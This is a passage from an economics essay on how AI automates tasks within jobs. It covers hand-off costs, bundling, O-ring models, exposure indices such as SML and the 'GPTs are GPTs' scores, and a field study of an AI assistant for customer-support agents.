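These are all correlations, as Demirer and colleagues stress. The data also cannot show whether anyone skipped the intermediate checks, because the researchers counted every use of AI the same way. So there is reasonable evidence that people use AI for neighbouring tasks, but not yet that they do so to reduce checking.

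### The cost of handing work over

Over a longer period, a firm can also change who does what. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage is proportional to all the skills her job requires, even though she uses only some of them at any moment. The cost of a job is then

(sum of the skills) × (time on the tasks + time to hand the work over)

A university pays a professor her full wage even while she wipes the board. It could pay someone else less to do it, but she would have to interrupt her lecture to find that person and explain what she wanted.

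In one of their numerical examples, a task needs 3 units of skill and 1 hour, and the next needs 1 unit of skill and 2 hours. If handing over work took no time, two specialists would cost 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, while one person with both skills would cost 4 × 3 = 12. But the first specialist needs 3 hours to explain the work to the second, and whoever finishes the second task needs half an hour to pass it on. The two specialists then cost 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 = 14.5 and the single worker costs 4 × 3.5 = 14, so the firm keeps the tasks together.

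Hand-off costs depend on where the firm divides the work. They are low after a finished design or a signed-off specification, and high partway through a piece of work, because the next person has to reconstruct what the last one knew. So a task is separable if the work before and after it is fairly self-contained. AI could make jobs broader by reducing the skill each task requires, or narrower by lowering hand-off costs, for instance by writing the summary that is passed on with the work. The model does not predict which effect is larger.

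### Learning one task by doing another

People also learn things from one task that help them with the next. In *Workflows and Automation*, Philip Trammell (2026) suggests that this may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of paying for one task at a time.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. Suppose each task takes four hours, and AI takes over the writing. If she debugs the unfamiliar code at 80% of her usual speed, debugging takes five hours, so the AI saves her three hours instead of four. If she works at half speed, debugging takes eight hours and the AI saves her no time.

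Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects a *workflow*. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more, because nobody needs the practice anymore. If machines also learn from each other's experience, automating two jobs brings more than twice the gain from automating one.

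Trammell's model and the chaining model both predict small gains followed by large ones, but they differ on which tasks are automated. In the chaining model, AI can take over a step it does badly because the step is part of a chain, whereas Trammell's model allows a worker to keep a task that AI does well because she learns from doing it. For example, the bookkeeper who learns about late payers by matching invoices may be right to keep doing the matching until software can deal with the late payers too.

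There is little direct evidence on how strong these learning effects are. Trammell says a recent paper by Shen and Tamkin found roughly what his debugging example describes.

### When the remaining task is the bottleneck

A single faulty seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring. In his theory, the quality of a product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the product. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) applies the idea to a single worker's job.

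She has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours she spends on it. If she divides her time equally, output is (a · h/n)^n. If machines do *k* of the tasks at quality θ, she can spend all her hours on the others, and output becomes

θ^k · (a · h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose she has eight hours and four tasks, and *a* is 1. She spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Machines then take over two tasks at quality 1.5, below her 2. She can now spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 36. Output would still be 16 if the machines' quality were only 1, half of what hers was. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism.

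The most a firm would pay her is the difference between its output with her and its output with machines alone. The table shows how this maximum changes as the machines improve, assuming that they are free and the price of the product stays the same.

| Machine quality, θ | Tasks she keeps | Output with her | Output without her | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
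| 1.5 | 2 | 36 | 5 | 31 |
| 3 | 1 | 216 | 81 | 135 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 1 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

Partial automation makes the worker far more valuable to the firm, because the quality of the one task she still does multiplies everything the machines produce. But her value falls to nothing once a machine does that task as well as she can when she spends the whole day on it. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the firm then has a better alternative to the worker, even if her work has become more valuable.

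Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. This holds for most of the table, but a score that rose steadily with machine quality would not predict the collapse in the last rows.

The size of the gains depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer with more time for strategy may well do it better, but a bookkeeper who spends twice as long on the phone with an angry supplier may get no further. *Automation Enables Specialization* found a smaller effect in a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who rotated between their usual job of scanning goods and taking payment and one in which they only scanned. They scanned over 10% faster when they did not have to take payment. The paper ruled out customers sorting themselves between tills and cashiers learning as explanations. But this is evidence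 about effort in a simple task and doesn't show that professionals do better work when they have more time for it.

### Demand and the number of tasks

Higher productivity per worker does not necessarily mean that many workers are employed. Imas argues that the effect of automation on employment depends largely on the elasticity of demand and the number of tasks in the job.

The elasticity of demand measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose each worker's output doubles and the price halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy about 41% more, and the firm needs 29% fewer workers. If it is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and the firm needs 41% more workers.

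The number of tasks in a job affects whether the firm automates any of them. Imas imagines that automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ someone to do them, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. So Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. On long routes a truck driver's job is mostly driving, while a consultant's combines research, analysis, presentations, client relations and other tasks. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living.

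But a job can lose this protection. A reader replied to Imas that a firm might wait until other companies had developed software for 19 of a job's 20 tasks and then invest in the last one. A job with many tasks would then become safer and better paid until it suddenly disappeared, as also happens in the O-ring table.

It's also not obvious how to count the tasks in a job. Imas notes that other people handle the loading and logistics for long-haul drivers, but only because haulage companies have divided the work that way. If drivers also loaded the trucks and dealt with customers, the same technology would threaten them less.

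### Weak bundles, strong bundles and messy jobs

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, therefore focus on how costly it is to split up the tasks in a job. In their model a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. AI can either help a person who still does both tasks, or do its task alone while a person does the other.

In a *weak bundle*, the firm can separate the tasks at little cost. AI takes over one task, the job becomes narrower, and workers lose out if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a *strong bundle*, the firm cannot hand one task to AI without the other, so AI improves the work but does not replace the worker, and workers keep more of the revenue.

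Notes from Princeton University on a talk by Garicano list three reasons why tasks may stay bundled. The worker may have to coordinate actions in real time, one task may provide knowledge that the worker needs for another, as in Trammell's model, or the firm may be able to measure only the joint result. If a patient gets worse, for example, a hospital may not know whether the scan reading or the advice to the surgeon was at fault, so it has a reason to make one person responsible for both.

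Radiology is Garicano's main example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. The journalist Peter Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, reports that radiology is now one of the best-paid medical specialties and one of the hardest to fill. Garicano's explanation is that radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons, train residents and sign the diagnosis. Growth in demand for scans could also explain it. And if the law requires a doctor's signature, a legislature could separate that part of the bundle by changing the law.

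The same three economists wrote a book on messy jobs that advises people to choose the messiest work. In his talk, Garicano described an "autonomy threshold", below which AI assists a person and above which it takes over. The messier the work, the better AI has to be to cross the threshold. AI is already crossing it for single tasks that are easy to check, such as writing a function for a well-specified program. It is mostly still below the threshold in nursing and store management, because these jobs mix thinking with physical and social work. The best-protected jobs depend on trust and authority, such as leading the reorganisation of a company.

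An unpredictable job is not necessarily safe from automation, though. As Coy reports, Garicano gives the example of a receptionist whose visitors all want something different. Most of their requests need little thought, so a kiosk may replace her. He concludes that messiness protects a job only if the work is also intellectually difficult. Kiosks may also work because they offer a short menu and leave visitors to work out which option fits, so the firm has shifted some of the work of interpreting requests to visitors instead of automating it.

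Strong bundles also protect some workers better than others. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a bundle can preserve a senior job while the junior job that used to supply one of its tasks disappears. For instance, a senior lawyer who gets first drafts from AI still has to advise the client, but may no longer need the junior who used to write them.

### Firms decide where a task ends

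The receptionist's employer redesigned the service so that a simpler machine would be enough, instead of waiting for one that could do her job as it was. This is a serious objection to the encapsulation claim, because if firms can reorganise work to encapsulate its tasks, then encapsulation is partly a result of automation and not only a cause of it.

The objection is hard to dismiss, because factory owners divided up pin making before anyone designed machines for it. It also makes the claim harder to test. If a firm reorganises a job and then automates part of it, someone who studies the job afterwards will see a machine doing a well-encapsulated task and count this as support for the claim, even if the task was not well encapsulated before the reorganisation.

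One way to save the claim is to make it about the cost of encapsulating a task. A firm can cheaply keep notes on suppliers so that software can handle disputes, but it is much harder to give the software the trust a bookkeeper has built up over twenty years. A firm would then automate a task when the saving exceeded the combined cost of reorganising and the machine. In principle, researchers could measure the cost of reorganising in advance, for example by timing hand-offs. Demirer and colleagues did not test this part of their model, because firms have not had AI long enough for redesigned jobs to appear in the data.

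Existing boundaries may also remain a fair guide for a while. In Gans's model, gradual improvements in technology shift the best division of tasks between jobs, but a firm saves very little by adjusting to each small shift. If reorganising is at all expensive, firms will probably put it off. Large changes come when the best number of separate jobs changes, or when firms adopt standard interfaces, which let work pass between people or machines in a fixed form. AI can also change jobs without automating anything, by reducing the context that people lose when they hand work over.

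Average exposure may still help predict where firms will reorganise. Redesigning a job has a large fixed cost, so a firm has more reason to do it if AI can perform half of the tasks rather than one in twenty. This is consistent with Demirer and colleagues' results, in which the share of exposed steps predicted the use of AI in both datasets, while the arrangement of those steps clearly mattered in only one. Gans, whose models show how misleading exposure scores can be, agrees that they are useful for deciding where to look.

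Exposure scores are much less useful for predicting what will happen to the workers. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read the scans. The hospital could ask its radiologists to oversee the AI as well as advise other doctors, or it could hire a specialist to oversee the AI and have the radiologists only advise doctors. The radiologists' exposure score would be the same in either case, but they would need different skills and might earn quite different salaries.

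## Rating tasks in advance: the suitability-for-machine-learning scores

Every exposure score begins with someone judging, task by task, what a machine could do. In *What can machine learning do?* (2017), Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed eight criteria for this judgement. They called a task that meets the criteria *suitable for machine learning* (SML). Their list is the closest Brynjolfsson's work comes to stating the encapsulation claim.

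### The 2017 criteria

The criteria describe tasks that suited supervised learning, the dominant method at the time, in which a system learns from examples paired with the right answers. An engineer setting up such a system must specify the task, a measure of performance and a source of training examples, but not how to do the task.

The table matches each criterion to the closest of the four conditions for an encapsulated task. This matching is an interpretation, because the two authors do not use those conditions.

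| Criterion | Example or reason | Nearest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | A loan application goes in, a likelihood of default comes out | Specified, self-contained |
| Large digital sets of examples | A system misses patterns that depend on things absent from its data | Self-contained, in part |
| Clear feedback, goals and metrics | Traffic flow across a whole city, not at one junction | Specified, checkable |
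| No long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense | Knowing where in a room a new object is likely to be | Self-contained, in part |
| No need for a detailed explanation | A system may detect pneumonia without being able to explain how | Checkable, loosely |
| Tolerance for error | Even the best systems make mistakes | Checkable, loosely |
| A pattern that does not change quickly | Spam filters keep up because new emails arrive so fast | Specified, loosely |
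| No special dexterity or mobility | Robots were clumsy in untidy surroundings | None |

Two of these matches need explaining. A doctor who will not accept a diagnosis without seeing the reasons for it cannot check it from the answer alone. And a firm that can tolerate some mistakes does not have to check every result.

The criteria do not cover separability, because they apply to one task at a time. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell say that the tasks in a job are interrelated, but their list does not require raters to consider whether a firm could separate a task from the rest of the job.

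Clear feedback also affects how good a machine can become. A system can learn by assisting workers and recording their decisions, but it may then become no more skilled than they are. In skin cancer, a biopsy shows whether the diagnosis was right, and programs that learned from biopsy results diagnosed images more accurately than doctors did. Psychiatric diagnosis, hiring and legal cases seldom provide such a clear answer.

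The list also departs from the older division between routine and non-routine work, which would have left selling and design to people. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought parts of sales suited machine learning surprisingly well, because a chatbot could learn from transcripts which answers led customers to buy. In their design example, an engineer states the weight, strength and cooling rate required of a heat exchanger, and software tests shapes in a simulator until one meets these requirements. They expected people to spend more of their time defining goals as machines got better at reaching them.

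### Scoring American occupations

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) applied an extended version of the rubric to the O*NET database. They started with 2,069 work activities, general descriptions that many occupations share. They recruited people through CrowdFlower, a website that pays the public for small jobs, to rate each activity on 23 statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". They then used these ratings to score 18,156 tasks and 964 occupations.

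| SML score | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.38 | 2.78 |
| Middle half | 3.25 to 3.68 | 3.40 to 3.50 |
| Mean | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Highest | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The five highest-scoring occupations were concierges, mechanical drafters, funeral directors, credit authorisers and brokerage clerks. The five lowest-scoring were massage therapists, animal scientists, archaeologists, public address announcers and plasterers. Some of these rankings are easy to believe, but it is odd that funeral directors, who spend much of their time with grieving families, scored almost as high as concierges.

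Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, so a typical occupation's rank depends on hundredths of a point. Averaging task scores accounts for much of this clustering. If tasks were assigned to occupations at random, about twenty to each, the occupations' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with the actual 0.11.

By these figures, roughly seven-eighths of the variation between tasks lies within occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give a standard deviation of 0.596 for tasks within an occupation. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.31 for all tasks, since tasks should not vary more within occupations, on average, than they do overall. Either way, a worker's occupation is a poor guide to how suitable any one of her tasks is for machine learning.

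The correlation between an occupation's score and its place in the wage distribution was only −0.14, so pay accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. Earlier computers had mostly replaced clerical and factory work in the middle of the wage range, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected machine learning to affect different workers.

Their best-known conclusion is that most occupations contain some suitable tasks, but few if any consist only of suitable tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They counted how many of an occupation's tasks scored above the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile of all tasks. Even at the 50th percentile, an occupation with twenty randomly chosen tasks would have about a one-in-a-million chance of all of them scoring above the threshold. They were therefore almost certain to reach this conclusion unless suitable tasks were heavily concentrated in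 particular occupations. Their result shows only that suitable tasks are spread widely. A relative threshold also cannot show how much work machines could do, because half of all tasks will always be above the median.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms should redesign jobs by regrouping suitable and unsuitable tasks. In MIT Sloan's *Machine learning will redesign, not replace, work*, Brynjolfsson gives the example of radiologists, who have 26 tasks. Reading scans suits machine learning, while explaining the results to a patient does not. But the scores cannot show whether a hospital could give those two tasks to different workers. If the two tasks form what Garicano and his co-authors call a strong bundle, the difference in their scores does not mean the job can be split.

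The 2018 paper also predicts that if machines take over the tasks with the clearest results, employers will find it harder to judge how well people are working, because the tasks left to them have noisier results. For example, a firm can count the invoices a bookkeeper has matched, but if she only handles disputes, it has to judge her by settlements that may have gone well or badly for reasons beyond her control. Workers whose pay depends on results would then carry more of the risk, and firms might have to pay them extra for it.

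### Exposure to language models

Daniel Rock, the third author of the 2018 paper, also worked on the best-known exposure measure for language models. It comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time an average worker needs for it by at least half without making the result worse. The result counts as equally good if its recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped.

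Raters gave each task one of three labels:

- *No exposure*: a model would not save half the time.
- *Direct exposure*: a model such as ChatGPT would save half the time by itself.
- *Exposure through software*: the model alone would not be enough, but someone could build software on top of it that would.

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation. α is the share of tasks with direct exposure. β adds half the share of tasks exposed through software, and ζ adds all of it. Suppose a bookkeeper's job has ten tasks, one directly exposed and four exposed through software. Its α is 10%, its β is 30% and its ζ is 50%. These scores are close to the averages for all occupations based on human raters' labels.

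The widely quoted figures, that 80% of workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, use β. The second figure depends heavily on the choice of score. According to the human raters, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only the model itself counts, and up to 49% do if all the imagined software counts in full. β gives the software half weight by convention, to allow for the cost of building it, and nobody estimated that weight from data. About 15% of tasks were directly exposed, and between 47% and 56% were exposed once software was included.

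This measure rests on different assumptions from SML. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had in mind a system that engineers train for one task, so they wanted a large set of examples of that task. A language model is already trained, so a worker can try it on almost any task that involves text. Eloundou and colleagues also assume that a person is still doing the task, and their score does not distinguish between a tool that helps that person and one that replaces them.

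Their rubric does include one condition for encapsulation, which is that a task be self-contained within a word limit. Raters had to imagine a model that could use at most 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it. The label for software relaxes this condition, since software could search a firm's documents for relevant information.

A task can still count as exposed without being encapsulated. The instructions for raters give negotiating purchases or contracts as an example of a task to label as exposed through software. Each side could write out its point of view, and a model could then propose a settlement, although many people would have to agree to work this way. The bookkeeper's dispute with her supplier would probably get the same label, even though it meets hardly any of the four conditions.

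Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, whereas SML scores had almost no relationship with pay. No workers in occupations that need little or no preparation have more than half of their tasks exposed by the β measure, compared with about 35% of workers in occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree. Animal scientists had the second-lowest SML score of any occupation, but Eloundou and colleagues' human raters placed them among the five most exposed, at 78%.

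### Who rates the tasks, and how far they agree

The people who rated tasks for SML needed no background in machine learning or in the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues used their own judgement and that of contractors experienced in reviewing model output, but concede that this group did not come from a wide range of occupations. The contractors mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier has to hand money across a counter and the merchant needs only a computer.

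They also had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, rate all the tasks. It agreed with the human raters about direct exposure on 81% of tasks, but the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. The 81% looks high because direct exposure is rare. If two raters each picked about 15% of tasks at random, they would agree on about 75% of all tasks. Agreement on whether a task had any exposure, including through software, was much more meaningful, at 82% with a correlation of 0.65. Even when GPT-4 rated the tasks twice with slightly different instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7.

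So the scores are rough for single tasks, which are what the encapsulation claim is about. They are more reliable for whole occupations, because some of the errors cancel out.

Different indices often disagree even about occupations. The research institute Epoch AI compared several that were built before language models became widespread. One linked the abilities that jobs require to tests of AI systems, and another matched task descriptions to the wording of AI patents. Among the AI indices, SML and the one based on tests of AI were the most closely correlated, but each explained only 8% of the variation in the other. The other pairs were essentially uncorrelated. The indices all rated managers and professionals as more exposed than older measures of automation did, but had little else in common.

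Eloundou and colleagues report seemingly much better agreement, but much of it may simply reflect that language models cannot do manual work. Together with pay, earlier indices explain 60% to 72% of the variation in their scores, and SML contributes positively. They combined eight measures to get this result, and several of those identify manual work or work for robots.

Averaging also makes it harder to test the encapsulation claim with SML scores, because the claim requires a task to meet several conditions at once and a task can have a high average without meeting them all. Suppose the eight criteria counted equally and a task scored 5 on seven of them and 1 on clear goals. Its average would be 4.5, higher than that of any task in the 2018 data, even though, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own account, a machine would have no clear target to learn from. They say they tried more complex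 combinations of the scores in a companion paper, but the published results for occupations are averages.

### Scoring tacit knowledge separately

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to build a measure that would not go out of date with each new model. The index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on four features, where 2 always means easier to automate:

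- how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task, on the theory that evolution has not had time to perfect skills that vary a lot
- how many digital examples of the task exist
- how little tacit knowledge it requires
- how small an advantage the human brain has in it, for instance in handling objects or reading emotions.

Management, science and technical occupations scored as most exposed on average, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed on three of the four features, but they also needed more of the fourth, tacit knowledge, which should protect them.

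The index gives all four features equal weight. Averaging them is reasonable if tacit knowledge only makes automation slower or more expensive. But if tacit knowledge prevents automation, a manager's job should score low however many digital examples there are. Schaal does not test which is right, so the high ranking of managers partly reflects the choice to average the scores.

The link between tacit knowledge and pay is also partly built into the instructions, which had the models consider whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. Senior people earn more, so a score based on seniority will rise with pay even if it has little to do with knowledge that people cannot put into words. One example in the instructions, inspecting a venue for an event, is closer to Polanyi's meaning. It requires a lot of tacit knowledge because customers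 do not fully state what they want and venues try to hide their faults.

Schaal's overall scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but in a regression they are negatively related to SML scores. Schaal takes the agreement with Eloundou and colleagues as validation, and it does suggest that the wording of the instructions matters less than one might fear. But both methods can rely on language models reading the same task descriptions, and *Global Automation Atlas* points out that agreement between models can come from shared errors. One of Schaal's three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title, including forest technicians.

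### Whether the scores predicted adoption

All these scores mainly describe what is possible in principle. Epoch AI criticises most of them for leaving out costs, incentives, regulation and the work of reorganising a firm. Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision showed how much costs alone can matter.

A task's rating can also depend on the country. *Global Automation Atlas* used a language model to rate the same tasks separately for 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43% of the ratings would have been "exposed" under American conditions but were not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. The model's stated reasons suggest that digital records and connected systems make a task easier to automate, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships makes it harder. This fits the encapsulation claim closely, but it is only a hypothesis because the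 reasons come from a language model and not from firms.

SML's record as a forecast is mixed at best. Epoch AI describes a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo of job advertisements, in which companies with more work exposed to AI hired more AI specialists and fewer people for the exposed roles. This held for three indices, but less robustly for SML. SML was also associated with increases in automation that workers reported in their jobs. That association disappeared once researchers allowed for features such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work, so it may have reflected older kinds of automation.

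Language models provided a harder test of the SML scores. By 2023, researchers had measured the effects of AI in customer support, translation, programming and consulting. Epoch AI found that these occupations were generally rated less exposed under SML, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated them all highly exposed. Schaal notes that when Brynjolfsson and two co-authors later studied employment, they used Eloundou's scores to identify the most exposed occupations.

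Schaal also cites research on Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Copilot, that found a correlation above 0.7 between the chatbot's use and Eloundou's scores. This is impressive, though Eloundou and her co-authors had an advantage over Brynjolfsson and Mitchell. Eloundou's raters had already seen what language models could do, so the scores partly described a new product.

The link between exposure and use is much weaker for single tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* compared how much people in 95 countries used the chatbot Claude for an activity with how exposed that activity was in their country. The standardised association was about 0.2 for broad types of work but only 0.02 for individual tasks. An index can therefore be a fair guide to which occupations will use AI even if it poorly predicts which of their tasks people will hand over.

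### The criteria in late 2026

In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Brynjolfsson (2019) said that people outperformed machines in most tasks other than mapping inputs to outputs, and would "almost surely continue to do so for decades." He named creativity, interpersonal skills and physical dexterity as human strengths. That forecast has held up poorly for work done on a computer. But he had allowed for "some amazing breakthrough" in the interview with MIT Sloan, and the 2018 paper warned that the rubric would need updating.

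Long reasoning is the criterion that has changed most. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception for chess and Go, which require long chains of reasoning, because a computer can simulate these games perfectly and so produce millions of practice games with known results. They added that most real-world work has no such simulator. Mathematics and programming turned out to have something similar, since a computer can check each step of a formal proof or run a program to see whether it works. This may explain why long reasoning stopped being a barrier first in work with checkable results, as Karpathy's account would predict.

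The same development has changed the criterion about errors. In 2017, needing provably correct answers made a task less suitable for machine learning, because statistical systems are never completely reliable. But if a computer can check each answer, the system can make many mistakes and still produce a proof that is guaranteed to be correct. Errors still matter when people have to spend time checking answers, as in the text tasks that Thompson reports.

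A firm also no longer needs a large set of examples for each task, or inputs and outputs in a fixed format, because a general model can often follow an instruction in ordinary English. Changing conditions are less of an obstacle, because a worker can give the model today's price list without retraining it. The 2,000-word limit in Eloundou's rubric and the assumption that a model cannot look up recent facts no longer apply. Some of what raters labelled as exposure through software in 2023 now comes with the model, so the share of tasks with direct exposure must have risen towards their upper estimate.

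The need for explanation is harder to judge. The image classifiers of 2017 could not give reasons for a diagnosis. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation is more useful to a doctor who can check the reasoning than to a patient who wants to know why the system turned him down for treatment.

Dexterity probably still limits AI in most manual work. Eloundou and colleagues found 34 occupations with no exposed tasks, nearly all of them physical, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. In *Global Automation Atlas*, robots and other physical machinery still account for about a quarter of the exposed tasks in high-income countries, but AI is central to these tasks less often than to information work.

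Models now have much of the background knowledge that people have written down, including much that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell would have called common sense. They still lack what nobody has recorded or given them. A model trained on every negotiation textbook would not have the information that the bookkeeper's supplier once did her firm a favour during a shortage. The remaining limit is therefore close to the condition that a task be self-contained.

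Clear goals matter as much as they did in 2017, but they are not strictly required. Language models can write letters and give advice partly by imitating people, even though nobody has a precise measure of success for these tasks. A model can therefore draft a reasonable offer for the disputed bill. But the firm's old settlements would be of little help in making a better offer, because they record what earlier bookkeepers agreed to, not whether a different sum would have kept the supplier happier.

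## A field experiment in customer support, and whether AI can absorb unwritten knowledge

A firm that answers technical questions by chat knows much more about its results than one that settles disputed bills. It handles thousands of similar conversations, keeps the text of each one, and records whether the agent solved the customer's problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied what happened when such a firm gave its support agents an AI assistant trained on these records.

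### The firm and the assistant

The firm is in the Fortune 500 and sells business software. The agents in the study help small American businesses with questions about things such as payroll, taxes and passwords. Most of the agents work in the Philippines. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and the agent spends most of it finding out what is wrong.

The support work is close to self-contained, because the customer and the agent share little beyond what they type. It is also separable, since agents work individually and the quality of one agent's work does not directly affect another's. But doing the work well is hard to explain in writing. The best agents ask more questions before they propose a solution, and they know how to calm an angry customer without sounding patronising.

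The software company that supplied the assistant built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its engineers trained the model further on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to conversations handled by the best agents. In another round of training, they favoured replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

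During a chat, the assistant suggests replies and offers links to the firm's documentation. Only the agent sees these, and she can use, edit or ignore them. If the assistant has too little training data on a topic, it suggests nothing. It complements the agent because she still runs the conversation.

### What happened to productivity

The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. Most of them received it between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, at different times even within the same team. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it, using the regression

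issues resolved per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β · AI + error

Here AI is 1 in the months when an agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having it. The agent effect accounts for lasting differences between people, and the month effect accounts for anything that changes for everyone, such as tax season. Suppose one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.4 issues an hour after getting the assistant, while another without it goes from 1.7 to 1.8 over the same months. The estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 issues an hour, and the difference in their starting levels does not affect the estimate.

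With the AI assistant, agents resolved an estimated 0.30 more issues an hour, a 15% increase over the earlier average of 1.97. They finished each chat about 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed on average.

| Agents | Change in issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
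| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Skill here means an agent's combined ranking on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction before getting the assistant. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate other agents took eight to ten months to reach. With the assistant, the most skilled and most experienced agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

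The 2023 working paper has slightly different figures. It covers 5,179 agents and reports gains of 14% on average and 34% for novice and less skilled agents. The later version puts the gain for that group at 30%.

### What the lack of randomisation costs

Managers chose which agents to train on the assistant and when, and they seem to have favoured good ones. Before getting it, the chosen agents resolved 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. When the researchers allowed only for month and location, the estimated gain was 24%. It fell to 15% once they also allowed for each agent's usual productivity and experience. This adjustment removes lasting differences between agents, but it would not correct the estimate if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway.

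This probably does not explain the whole gain. Productivity jumped in the first month after an agent got access, and the date of access depended partly on when the two people who ran all the training sessions were free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also predicted each agent's start date from the date on which the first person in her team got the assistant, so that a manager's choices within the team mattered less. The estimate then rose to 0.55 issues an hour. Favouritism towards strong agents therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the result, but the estimate nearly doubles with the method, so giving a single figure of 15% makes the gain look much more certain than it is.

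The firm ran a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which showed similar effects. However, the researchers did not know which agents were in the control group, so they had to compare the agents who got the assistant with all the agents without it. This loses most of the benefit of randomising.

A staggered roll-out can also distort the results of a standard regression if the assistant's effect changes over time, because the regression partly uses agents who already have the assistant as a comparison for those who get it later. The researchers got similar results with several newer methods that avoid this problem.

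Later evidence from the same occupation also shows large differences between agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with customer-service agents divided into five groups. AI cut response times by about 12% in one group but lengthened them by about 9% in another, where customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes.

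### What the assistant learned

*The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes how a firm that wanted to copy its best agents in the 1980s would have built an expert system, with rules that engineers drew from interviews. The support assistant was instead trained on many past conversations by agents of varying ability, along with the firm's records of how each one turned out. Training made the model more likely to produce replies like those in the successful conversations. It learned, for example, that "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tends to go with good results. When a new agent reaches a similar point in a chat, the assistant suggests what a good agent might have written. If she sends it, she sees how the customer reacts and may pick up the habit.

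Brynjolfsson and Raymond (2022) describe this kind of learning as progress in the "codification of tacit knowledge". This codification is odd because it produces a set of numbers inside a model. The firm can copy them to every agent's screen, but nobody can read them as a manual, whereas people can read the tutoring guidance in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

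If the assistant spreads good agents' habits, agents who follow its suggestions should gain more, and they did. The gain was about 10% for the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month and close to 25% for the fifth who followed the most. But the agents with the most to gain may have been the most willing to follow the suggestions.

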